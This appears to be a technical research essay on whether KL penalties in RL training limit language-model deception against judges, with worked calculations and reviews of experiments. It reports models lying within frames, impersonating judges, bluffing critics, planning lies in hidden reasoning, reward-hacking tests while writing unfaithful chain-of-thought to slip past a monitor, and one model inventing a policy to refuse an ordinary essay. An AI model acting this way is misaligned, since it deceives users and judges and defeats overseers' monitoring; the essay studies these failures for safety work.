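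Smith and colleagues found a different problem when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. This identity was very hard to dislodge, while telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen had a weaker effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, the resulting false statements would not be lies.

On the other side, Al Zami and colleagues follow the benchmark Liars' Bench in counting any assertion the model believes to be false as a lie. They take the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. On this view, a character's false assurance counts whatever its purpose. Smith and colleagues accept that known falsehoods are easier to elicit and would include many cases of strategic deception. They object that the definition doesn't settle whether fiction is false or whether a prompt has changed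 the model's belief. The definition can also miss deception because, as Marks and colleagues have noted, a model might mislead people by switching to a character who is honestly ignorant.

The KL penalty depends on how probable the reference model makes a text, not on whether the model intends to deceive. The reward depends on whether the judge believes the text. If the reference writes convincing lies only as a performance, a policy can reproduce them with the same KL penalty for a customer who doesn't know it's a performance.

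Smith and colleagues' argument is stronger as a warning about evidence. A model may lie readily in an obviously staged scene and much less readily when a customer asks an ordinary question. Rates from role-play benchmarks could then greatly overstate how often the same reference model deceives when it slips unprompted into an advertisement. If a frame changes what the model represents as true, the resulting falsehoods would not count as deception under the definition used here, but they could harm a customer just as badly. Misleading falsehoods are therefore worth recording separately from the evidence about belief.

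### Base models and chat models

The reference model can be a pretrained base model or a chat model, and results for one may not hold for the other. A base model continues a customer's question as a web page would, perhaps with an advertisement, a forum reply or more questions. Chat training makes the assistant's voice far more probable, which should increase the KL penalty for entering other frames, but it might not change what the model says within them. Qi and colleagues found that safety training left the later parts of harmful answers largely unchanged, and honesty training could have the same weakness.

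The experiments on Alpaca, Minerva, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B all used instruction-tuned models. Most set the frame in the prompt, so they provide evidence about deception within a frame, not about the KL penalty for entering it. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic models are closer to base models because they learned only to predict text, and they show personas can arise without any chat training.

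Ward and colleagues found that the average truthfulness of a base model, davinci-002, did not fall after a long series of untruthful answers, though its answers did become more harmful after harmful ones. The model was choosing between two supplied answers, which is a poor guide to what a base model would write freely, so the result is weak evidence that base models do not write falsehoods in untruthful frames.

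### Measuring the rate of deception in a reference

A developer can measure both parts of the cost directly. For a prompt such as the purifier question, the procedure would be:

1. Sample many complete answers from the exact reference, with the system prompt used in training and at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.
2. Label the frame of each answer, and note where the frame changes.
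3. Label an answer deceptive if it makes a false claim about the product, if readers who see only the answer come to believe that claim, and if the reference consistently rejects the claim when asked plainly in a fresh conversation.
4. Estimate π_ref(F) as the share of answers in the frame and π_ref(D|F) as the deceptive share of those, then take negative logarithms.

If 200 of 100,000 answers were advertisements and 100 of those were deceptive, the estimates would be 6.2 nats to enter the frame and 0.7 nats to deceive within it, as in the earlier example. The sampling error on the total would be about 0.1 nats.

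Mislabelling frames distorts the results less than mislabelling deception does. If the classifier also mislabels 500 sober, honest answers as advertisements, entering the advertisement frame appears to take 5.0 nats of KL and deceiving within it 1.9, but the total is still 6.9. If the deception judge instead wrongly flags 1% of all answers as deceptive, the reference model appears to deceive about ten times as often as it does, and the total falls to about 4.5 nats. People should therefore check the answers the judge flags.

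Ordinary sampling fails to detect deception when the frame is rare. If none of N sampled answers is deceptive, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a deceptive answer is about 3/N. With β at 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a lie's reward advantage can offset up to 10 nats of KL divergence, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. To rule out a probability that high, a developer would need about 66,000 answers to a single prompt, none of them deceptive. With β at 0.05, the limit is 20 nats, and the developer would need about 1.5 billion answers.

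The alternative is to produce rare frames deliberately and correct for having done so, a method known as *importance sampling*. The developer could ask the reference for a sales pitch and keep only the first 20 or so tokens of each result. Call this opening s, and its probability under the sales request q(s). The developer then places s after the customer's original question, without the sales request, and lets the reference finish the answer. Each answer receives the weight

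π_ref(s|x) / q(s)

where x is the original question. The average weight, counting answers outside the frame as zero, estimates π_ref(F). Counting only deceptive answers within the frame gives the joint probability, and dividing the second figure by the first gives π_ref(D|F). If the two averages were 0.002 and 0.0006, entering the frame would cost 6.2 nats and deceiving within it 1.2.

The developer needs to remove the sales request before the reference finishes the answer. Otherwise, the developer would measure how often the model deceives when asked to sell, and that rate may be much higher than it is without the request. The weights also matter, because a single advertising slogan can be extremely improbable even when advertisements as a whole are not.

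The estimate becomes unstable if a few openings carry most of the weight, and it will usually be too low if the sales request rarely produces the openings that matter. It helps to mix openings from several sources, such as requests for reviews, testimonials and one-sided arguments, and answers from policies already trained against the judge. The developer can compare the weighted estimate with a direct count on frames that appear often enough to count, before trusting it on frames that ordinary sampling would miss.

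## Does a visible frame warn the judge?

A frame that makes falsehoods likely under the reference may also make the judge skeptical. If the answer to the purifier question begins "Here is a story", the reference will readily describe a purifier that removes carbon monoxide, but the judge has no reason to believe the real one does. Similarly, most readers know that advertisements exaggerate. In such a frame, deception would add little KL divergence but earn no reward. This objection is serious because it holds even if all the arithmetic so far is correct.

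Deception benefits the policy only if the frame raises the probability of the lie under the reference model by more than it lowers the judge's trust. This is hardest with an explicit announcement, easier with a shift of tone, and perhaps easiest when the policy sets the frame in reasoning that the judge never reads.

### How much distrust is enough?

Suppose a lie's reward advantage is proportional to the judge's confidence, and is 1 when the judge fully believes the lie. In the advertising example with β at 0.1, the ideal policy deceives half the time when the advantage is 0.69, so it would be mostly honest if the judge's confidence in advertisements were below 69%. With β at 0.05, the judge's confidence would have to be below 35%.

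A sensible judge would trust some frames more than others. Suppose its confidence in a frame equals the share of the reference's answers there that are honest, so if half of advertisements deceive, its confidence in them is one half. Deception then earns the least reward in the frames where it adds the least divergence. The table shows this trade-off with β at 0.1.

| Share of answers in the frame that deceive | Judge's confidence | Penalty for deceiving within the frame | Confidence minus penalty |
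|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The last column is highest for the frame in which 10% of answers are deceptive. If d is the share of deceptive answers, the column equals (1 − d) + β log d, which is largest when d equals β. If the frame were as rare as the advertisement, which appears in one answer in 500, entering it would subtract another 0.62. Only the 10% frame would then stay above zero, and the ideal policy would deceive about 62% of the time with it, compared with 13% for the advertisement. Labelled fiction would do worse than either because the judge's confidence would be close to zero.

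So the objection is strong for frames that everyone distrusts and much weaker for respectable ones, such as a product review or an expert's summary. It also assumes a better judge than most, one whose confidence matches the reference's honesty. But training makes the policy less honest than the reference within the frame, so unless someone updates the judge, it will overestimate the policy's honesty.

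A KL penalty can't make up for bad answers that the judge accepts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the penalty holds a model to the reference's mix of good and bad answers among those the judge accepts. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training was already suppressing the bad answers that the judge accepted, and raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Unless the judge rejects advertisements, which takes them out of the mix, the reference determines how many of them are deceptive.

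### Obvious changes that judges rewarded

Nobody seems to have trained a model against a judge and tested whether labelling fiction protects the judge. But judges have rewarded other changes of format that a careful reader could hardly miss.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned a routine from a judge that reasons before scoring. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model refused and cited a platform policy against writing text. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised its refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected over 100 answers and found this routine throughout.

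The much larger model used as the gold standard gave these answers high scores. The researchers rewrote its instructions to target the routine, but this judge still didn't detect it. GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training, preferred the trained model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

Something similar happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in the runs without a debate opponent. A Gemini model solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the final answers were correct. The solver learned to add commentary in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. In one wrong solution to a problem about a secretary's pile of letters, it wrote a long series of these comments approving its own logic, and the judge accepted the answer. About 90% of solutions contained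 such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but its assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A human judge would probably have noticed both tricks. Both also differ from a fiction label, which gives the judge a reason to disbelieve the text, whereas a fake verdict gives it a reason to approve. Neither result shows that the new format had a low KL penalty. The Llama run had no penalty, and an ordinary chat model would very rarely invent a policy against essays, so a strong enough penalty might have prevented the routine. The results do show that a frame can be visible to a model judge without making it more cautious.

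### When everyone knows it is a pitch

Advertising and campaigning are less strange, and the audience knows the writer wants something. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them while playing 20 different people.

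One training method fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of the messages. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation in the pitches and disinformation in the statements and posts. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against the untrained one.

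| Setting and model | Gain with the audience | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but false content became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

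The sales results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales rose and its misrepresentation increased only slightly, while Qwen's misrepresentation rose more steeply and its sales hardly changed. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and its results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider gap than Llama's reported increase. When El and Zou used a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar attributes, misrepresentation in sales still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average.

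Neither training method included a KL penalty. The first used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, and the second, text feedback, only added prediction of the audience's thoughts. The experiment is therefore evidence that audiences can reward messages from a less honest model, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty failed to restrain the model. El and Zou mention work by Kaczér and colleagues in which KL regularisation reduced misalignment from fine-tuning but also hurt performance.

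Still, we can calculate the minimum KL penalty these changes would have incurred. By the formula for occasional deception, raising the flagged share from 1.66% to 4.79% requires only 0.02 nats of divergence from the untrained model, which would lower the reward by 0.002 at a β of 0.1. The increase for Llama's sales pitches requires about 0.0002 nats. Real training would diverge by more than these minimums, but a penalty on total divergence clearly can't be relied on to stop increases this small.

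Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. About 97% of the pitches had no flagged misrepresentation, so this doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. It still points to a gap in the objection, because people had to choose between two pitches, and any general distrust of pitches applied equally to both. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found something consistent with this in mathematics, where the model exploited the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it scored each solution alone.

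Distrust might still limit how much a speaker gains from lying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private account of its abilities and limits. GPT-4o played the client and chose the winner after seeing only the bidders' public statements. When bidders submitted a single proposal and had no instructions about deception, 84–94% of sessions contained at least one false claim. Explicit permission to deceive increased the density of lies but hardly changed the win rates.

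That result could mean that the client discounts bids, or that the extra lies were badly chosen. The next experiment supports the second explanation. After Qwen reflected on a previous contest and rewrote its strategy, its win rate with permission to deceive rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. Ying and colleagues revised only the models' instructions, not their weights, so there was no KL penalty to test. But the client already knew these were bids, and a bidder still learned to win with more deception.

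### Frames that increase trust

An earlier experiment with human judges is probably the best evidence that a change of style can make readers less careful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. They gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

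People approved of the models' work more often after training, but the work was hardly more correct. With a reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points. More importantly, people accepted wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%, and wrong programs 47.9% of the time, up from 29.6%. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they were fooled.

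Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence. The original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced convincing quotations and statistics and kept its argument consistent. One judge cited the invented statistics as the reason for agreeing. Figures and quotation marks make a passage look careful, so this style could raise a reader's trust even though the original model is still fairly likely to fill it with inventions. The visibility objection depends on these two things not occurring together.

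We don't know whether this style had a low KL penalty. Wen and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and followed common RLHF practice, which usually includes a KL penalty. They don't give its coefficient, β, in the main text, and they compared models before and after training, not at different values of β. When they trained with actual correctness as the reward, the models misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore probably the cause, but this result doesn't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped.

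### Debate, where the prompt supplies the frame

When a debate prompt assigns a side, the policy can adopt an advocate's voice with almost no KL penalty. If half of the reference's speeches in that role are deceptive, any reward advantage for deception makes the ideal policy deceive more than half the time. If a tenth are, an advantage of 0.22 is enough when β is 0.1. Whether deception earns such an advantage depends on whether the judge allows for the speaker being an advocate.

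Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested this with questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended opposite answers, one right and one wrong, over two rounds of speeches. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the debater's side.

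Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the stories as before training. So the judge did better with more skilful debaters, even though one of them always defended the wrong answer.

For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to persuade the judge with no opponent, a setup called *consultancy*. The consultant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with it in 72% of cases even before consultancy training, so they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to make it better calibrated. That fine-tuning is close to an explicit warning, since it taught the judge from many examples how far to trust a lone advocate.

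The warning worked at first, when the judge sided with the consultant only 36% of the time. After consultancy training this rose to 50%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. This implies that the consultant became more persuasive to about the same degree whether it was right or wrong. If accuracy stayed at 68%, its average over the whole of training, the judge accepted about 18% of wrong answers before training and 32% after. The consultant was right half the time, so siding with it 50% of the time is not excessive trust, but training removed the initial scepticism that had protected the judge from some wrong answers.

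The results suggest that hearing the other side protects a judge better than knowing that a speaker is partisan. When the judge read two consultants' independently written speeches together, its accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% for debate. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that the debaters' rebuttals mattered. Seeing the evidence for both answers seems to have helped the judge more.

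This experiment did have a KL penalty. Arnesen and colleagues used a version of direct preference optimisation on pairs of speeches, with β set to 0.5. That sounds strong beside the 0.05 and 0.1 in earlier examples, but they also multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 for debate and by 10 for consultancy. At the optimum of their main loss,

β × (difference in log-ratio between two speeches) = γ × (difference in the judge's confidence)

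where the log-ratio compares the policy's probability for a speech with the reference's, and γ is the multiplier. Dividing β by γ gives an effective coefficient of about 0.07 for debate and 0.05 for consultancy. If one speech raises the judge's confidence by half as compared with another, say from 0.25 to 0.75, the ideal debater would multiply its odds under the reference by e⁷, or about 1,100.

The reference model wasn't especially honest either. It was the starting model for training, which Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, many of whom were defending wrong answers. Such a model gives high probability to confident arguments for the wrong side whenever it is prompted to argue that side. An honest reference therefore can't explain the gain in accuracy, and because they didn't report a comparison of different values of β, the penalty's contribution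 is unclear.

### A critic that learned to exaggerate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* assigned roles but let the solver, Alice, choose any answer. A critic, Bob, commented on her solution before the judge gave its verdict. One Gemini model played both roles. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's, so he gained whenever the judge rejected her answer, even if it was right.

Bob received one of two prompts. The "Honest Broker" prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and to point out only errors that changed the answer. The other told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Early in training he often conceded that she was right, but by the end he rarely did, and his behaviour was the same under both prompts. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. The "Honest Broker" prompt therefore had no lasting effect on Bob, whose reward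 favoured attack.

The judge still held up well. Its instructions included a warning that Bob had orders to find flaws "even if the solution is correct", and it worked through his objections step by step. Its verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, whereas without Bob they steadily got worse. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference at the peak is modest, but accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate and fell without it. That later difference matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

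The warning was much less effective in another set of runs with a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, claimed she had misread the question, and emphasised his claims with bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed, even though it had the same warning about him. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable, although she adopted some of the same tactics. A warning seems to help mainly when the judge can check the claims.

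Even the stronger judge needed a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs with no word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues report in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalising Bob for exceeding the limit. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. According to the paper, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems and found that Alice's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge.

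Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't regard it as a failure in itself if Bob, the critic, lies. Only Alice's first answer is used after training, so Bob can act like a defence lawyer as long as his attacks improve that answer. On this view, an honest anchor matters much more for Alice than for Bob. But one model plays both parts, and they didn't test whether learning to bluff as Bob affects its honesty elsewhere.

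The study also gave Alice a deceptive frame through her prompt, which told her to produce a wrong answer, make it convincing, and use her private reasoning to plan where to hide the mistake. At first she complied, though she sometimes revealed the deception by mentioning the instruction. Over training she stopped deceiving and solved the problems correctly, with a peak accuracy similar to that under the normal prompt. Evidently, a deceptive frame is not enough to sustain deception when honest work earns more reward, even if the prompt supplies the frame and Alice incurs no KL penalty for producing it.

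With a KL penalty, this recovery might have been harder. A reference model given the same prompt would have assigned a wrong answer high probability, so the penalty would have applied when Alice answered honestly. The paper describes its training algorithm only as proprietary, and its account of the method gives no KL setting, so it is not evidence for or against the idea of an honest anchor.

### Reasoning that the judge doesn't see

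The visibility objection depends on the judge reading the tokens that set the frame. Many models now reason privately before they answer, and in the debate study the judge saw only the final text. A policy could plan a lie in its private reasoning and then answer in a sober tone. With the plan in its context, the reference model would assign the lie a high probability, while the judge would see nothing suspicious.

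Suppose the reference writes such a plan in one of every 10,000 answers to the purifier question and follows it with a sober, convincing lie half the time. The plan adds 9.2 nats and the lie adds 0.7, for a total of 9.9. That is more than the 6.9 nats for a deceptive advertisement but far less than the 20.7 for nine sober lies without a plan. The judge also has no advertisement to discount. If it fully believes the lie, the reward advantage is 1 and the penalty at a β of 0.1 is 0.99, so the ideal policy lies about half the time. If the judge only half believed the advertisement, the ideal policy would deceive in 13% of answers.

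A developer measuring how often the reference model deceives would therefore have to let it reason first, because its answers without reasoning could look much more honest.

Trained models don't necessarily use their reasoning in this way. A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied a related problem in *KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team trained Olmo and Qwen models of about 32 billion parameters on programming problems that the models could almost never solve. The models could still pass the tests through three loopholes, which the team described in the system prompt and asked them not to use.

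The models learned to exploit the loopholes with or without a KL penalty, but the penalty changed the reasoning they wrote first. In three repeated runs with Olmo, a β of 0.02 consistently made the reasoning less faithful to what the model then did. The model would reason as if it were trying to solve the problem and then write code that cheated. About 70% of Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and close to 100% was unfaithful with it.

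The likely explanation is that the models didn't need to reason about the loopholes to use them. Writing about cheating added divergence from the reference without earning any reward, so the penalty pushed the reasoning back towards ordinary problem-solving. The Olmo runs support this, since the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was unfaithful than when the team trained the model to be faithful.

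This is nearly the reverse of setting a frame in private. The policy's reasoning stayed close to the reference's, but its answer diverged, even though writing a plan to cheat should have made the cheating code more probable under the reference. This may be partly because the team added the penalty to the loss. Yao and colleagues identified an error in such penalties that would remove the incentive to write a plan that lowers later divergence.

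The judge here was also a set of automated tests, which cannot become suspicious. The risk was of misleading the monitor that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. The KL penalty removed a warning that would otherwise have been visible to that monitor, and the reference model's honest style of reasoning made the disguise so convincing.

When UK AISI applied the KL penalty only to the final code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. For the purifier policy, however, the same change would exclude the 9.2 nats for planning the lie and count only the 0.7 nats for telling it. With β at 0.1 and a judge that accepted the lie, the ideal policy would then deceive almost every time. Exempting private reasoning from the penalty may therefore make that reasoning more faithful but also weaken the restraint on deception.

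The team also tried deducting 0.5 for unfaithful reasoning, while passing the tests by cheating earned a reward of 4. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful, but the model kept cheating. Models whose reasoning openly mentioned the cheating misbehaved about three times as often on separate tests as models that cheated without mentioning it. The team is unsure whether rewarding faithfulness would eventually teach a model to satisfy the monitor in some other way.

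## Can the penalty be made to depend on context?

Every calculation so far has used one β for all tokens and prompts, and a reference model that conditions on the policy's own opening when predicting the rest. A developer could change either of these, or replace the KL divergence with another measure. The aim would be to penalize a deceptive advertisement by more than 6.9 nats without raising the penalty on honest answers as much.

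The lie-detector experiment by Cundy and Gleave seems to be the only one that tested whether any of these changes improves honesty, and it tested only the simplest change, raising β everywhere. A higher β helped when the policy learned from its own samples, but made no significant difference with direct preference optimisation.

### A higher β for factual questions

The penalty coefficient can depend on the prompt x:

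maximise E[r] − β(x) · KL(π || π_ref)

Suppose a classifier sets β(x) to 0.3 when the prompt calls for a factual answer and to 0.1 otherwise. On the purifier question, always writing deceptive advertisements now lowers the reward by 2.07 instead of 0.69. If a deceptive advertisement gets one more point of reward than an honest one, the ideal policy deceives in 2.7% of answers, compared with 96% when β is 0.1.

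The classifier should read only the prompt. If it also read the answer and lowered β for anything that sounded like an advertisement, the policy could reduce its own penalty by changing its tone, which is the behaviour the design is meant to prevent.

A higher β also slows useful learning. Suppose the reference gives an unusually clear, honest explanation in 1% of its answers, and the judge scores it 0.5 higher than the rest. The ideal policy gives that explanation 60% of the time with β at 0.1, but only 5% of the time with β at 0.3. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a small model trained to summarise posts. Raising β kept the policy closer to the reference but limited exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak score on a separate "gold" reward.

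Another option is to scale β by the reward. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trained a model to locate items on a screen, multiplied β by each answer's reward divided by the maximum possible reward. The paper's reason is close to the problem here, which is that the KL penalty may stay low on a high-reward answer because the original model already gives that answer a high probability. The change improved results by 1.8% over the best fixed β. But a deceptive advertisement and an honest answer that both earned the maximum reward would still get the ordinary β.

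### Heavier weights on frame-setting tokens

A developer could instead give each token its own weight, a_t:

penalty = β · Σ_t a_t [ log π(y_t|s_t) − log π_ref(y_t|s_t) ]

If the tokens that open the advertisement have a weight of 3 and the rest a weight of 1, the total rises from 6.9 to 19.3 nats. At a β of 0.1, the new total lowers the reward by 1.93, which more than cancels one point of extra reward.

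However, if the weights are unequal, a policy that always deceives can lower its total penalty by moving its divergence to tokens with low weights. If the first 20 tokens have extra weight, the policy can write 20 tokens in a sober tone and then start advertising. This may produce more divergence than an immediate switch, since the reference may rarely change tone midway, but it avoids the extra weight. If a classifier picks out the tokens that sound like advertising, the policy can shift into advertising gradually, so that no single token stands out.

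Existing token-weighted methods weren't designed to detect frames. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the reference model compare two answers, then give more weight to the tokens it attends to more when producing its verdict. They reset the first token to the average weight because models attend heavily to initial tokens whatever they contain, and the openings in the training data seemed unimportant. This could prevent the token that starts an advertisement from getting extra weight.

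The highest weights often fell on words such as "Yes", "No" and "doesn't", which are closer to the claim than to the frame. But once the advertisement has begun, the false claim adds only 0.7 nats, so tripling its weight would raise the total penalty to just 8.3 nats.

In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) multiply the same log-ratios by a weight that changes during training, but they describe a larger weight as a looser penalty. The algebra seems to support the opposite reading. In their formula for the optimum, a token's reward equals its coefficient β_t times its log-ratio, plus a constant, so for a given reward, a larger coefficient means a smaller departure from the reference. The direction matters because actually halving the penalty on the opening tokens would reduce the advertisement's total to 3.8 nats.

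One earlier method clearly relaxes the penalty where the reference is uncertain. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiply each token's log-ratio by

[ (H_max − H) / H_max ]^k

where H is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution (how evenly it spreads its probability), H_max is the largest possible entropy, and k is a setting. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. The model had to depart from its earlier habits at a few uncertain tokens, and it learned to do so much better with this "prioritized" penalty than with the ordinary one.

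The first words of an answer may also be uncertain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, H_max is 10.8 nats. If the reference has an entropy of 3 nats at each opening token and k is 10, the weight on those tokens is about 0.04. The 6.2 nats for entering the advertising frame then count as 0.24. Even with full weight on all later tokens, the total penalty falls from 6.9 nats to 0.9.

Work on reasoning suggests why this would be a problem. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that a minority of high-entropy tokens determine which direction the text takes, and that these tokens account for nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning. The choice between a sober answer and an advertisement could be made at such a token.

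*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) applies a weaker KL penalty to high-entropy tokens and a stronger one to low-entropy tokens, which often carry factual knowledge. This may preserve facts in an ordinary answer. After an advertising opening, however, the reference model may assign high probability to exaggeration, and a strong penalty would then keep the policy exaggerating too. None of these token-weighting experiments measured honesty.

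### A reference that sees a different context

Changing what the reference reads could deal with the problem more directly. A simple version puts an instruction c, such as "answer accurately and do not exaggerate", before the customer's question:

Σ_t KL( π(·|x, y_<t) || π_ref(·|c, x, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the answer so far. *On-policy context distillation* uses nearly the same formula to teach a model to behave as if it had seen an instruction. The version in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) also divides the sum by the length of the answer, which would weaken the penalty here.

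In the purifier example, suppose the instruction makes advertisements 20 times rarer, one in 10,000 instead of one in 500. The penalty for entering the frame is then 9.2 nats, and the total is 9.9. If the instruction also reduces the deceptive share of advertisements from half to a tenth, the total rises to 11.5. This is an improvement, but the reference model still conditions on the advertisement the policy has written so far, so the instruction may have less and less effect as the text continues.

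Fu, Yu and colleagues measured this fading for refusals in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They instructed a frozen copy of a model to be safe and compared its predictions with those of the same model without the instruction, at each token of 500 harmful answers. The divergence was highest in the first ten tokens and faded after about 30.

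Fu and colleagues trained models to match the instructed copy on text the models wrote themselves, and this still gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed examples. Refusals mostly depend on the opening of a response, where the instruction has the most effect, but deception may depend on claims that come much later.

They also found a way to choose the instruction, by measuring how often each candidate turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. Among the three instructions they trained with, those that did so more often also produced safer models. A developer could similarly test honesty instructions by counting how many deceptive answers each one turns into honest ones.

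Research on mathematics gives another reason not to rely on an instruction alone. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer and learns to match a teacher's predictions at each token. Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a teacher that reads a mistaken or repetitive answer may predict more of the same. More than 60% of the student answers they sampled contained an extended stretch of low divergence between student and teacher. Stopping an answer when such a stretch appeared cut the average length by 60%, while average accuracy rose from 30.3% to 31.1%. The discarded text therefore seems to have taught the student little. However, low divergence can also mean that the student is right.

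*Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on problems they usually failed. Divergence from the teacher fell during training, but accuracy also fell in all eight configurations the paper counted. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the main test had only 30 problems and three repeated runs of one configuration gave changes of −20.0, −6.7 and 0.0 percentage points. The same training code improved a weaker student on easier problems by 4.6 points. Yang and colleagues think that errors in the student's answers led the teacher to reinforce those errors, though the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

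To avoid the problem, the developer would have to replace the frame in the reference's context:

Σ_t [ log π(y_t|x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t|x, h(y_<t)) ]

where h rewrites the answer so far in a plain and honest voice. If the advertisement contains 20 false tokens and each is 2 nats less likely in the plain context, those tokens add 40 nats. Forty such tokens would add 80. At a β of 0.1, even the first figure lowers the reward by 4, far more than a lie could earn on a scale from 0 to 1.

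Replacing just the opening would be much less effective. After a plain opening, the reference might put a weight of 0.0001 on sales copy, but the sentences that followed would shift its weight back to sales copy. In the mixture model, this second change of frame can add at most 9.2 nats, however long the advertisement is. With 6.2 nats for the original opening and 0.7 for the lie, the total is about 16. For the penalty to keep growing, the developer has to keep rewriting the context as the answer continues.

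With repeated rewriting, the sum averaged over the policy's answers is still a KL divergence, as long as h uses only text the policy has already written. Each prediction is a probability distribution, so together the predictions define a new reference. The smallest penalty the policy can incur for deceiving then depends on how often this new reference deceives.

h is difficult to write. It has to remove the sales voice and any earlier falsehoods but keep everything the next sentence depends on. Any falsehoods it leaves in may make further falsehoods more likely, and removing too much makes honest text surprising as well. An extra 0.1 nats per token would add 40 nats to the penalty on an honest 400-token answer, as much as the 20 false tokens add. The rewriter would also be another model that the policy could learn to fool, for example by implying a claim that the rewriter fails to recognise.

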